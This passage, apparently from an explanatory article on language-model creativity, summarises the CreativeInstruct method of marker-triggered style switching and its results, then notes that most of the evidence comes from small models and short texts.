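*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a tuned model to insert a marker that switches it to a looser style, closer to a base model's, for part of an answer. Human judges rated its stories more creative than those of ordinary tuned models in 70.3% of cases, and Sahu and colleagues report no loss of quality. With later reinforcement learning, the same model also improved by about 5 percentage points more on a mathematics test than an ordinary tuned model did. Variety may be useful even for tasks with one right answer, because a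 model that tries different approaches has more chances to find one that works.

Much of this evidence comes from small models and short texts. The three DPO-based methods were tested on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and RISE-RL on one with 4 billion. The experiment with named authors used GPT-4o, a far more capable model, but its passages were no longer than 450 words and it didn't measure variety. A novel has to sustain its voice and avoid repeating scenes over hundreds of pages, which a five-word list or a single paragraph can't test.
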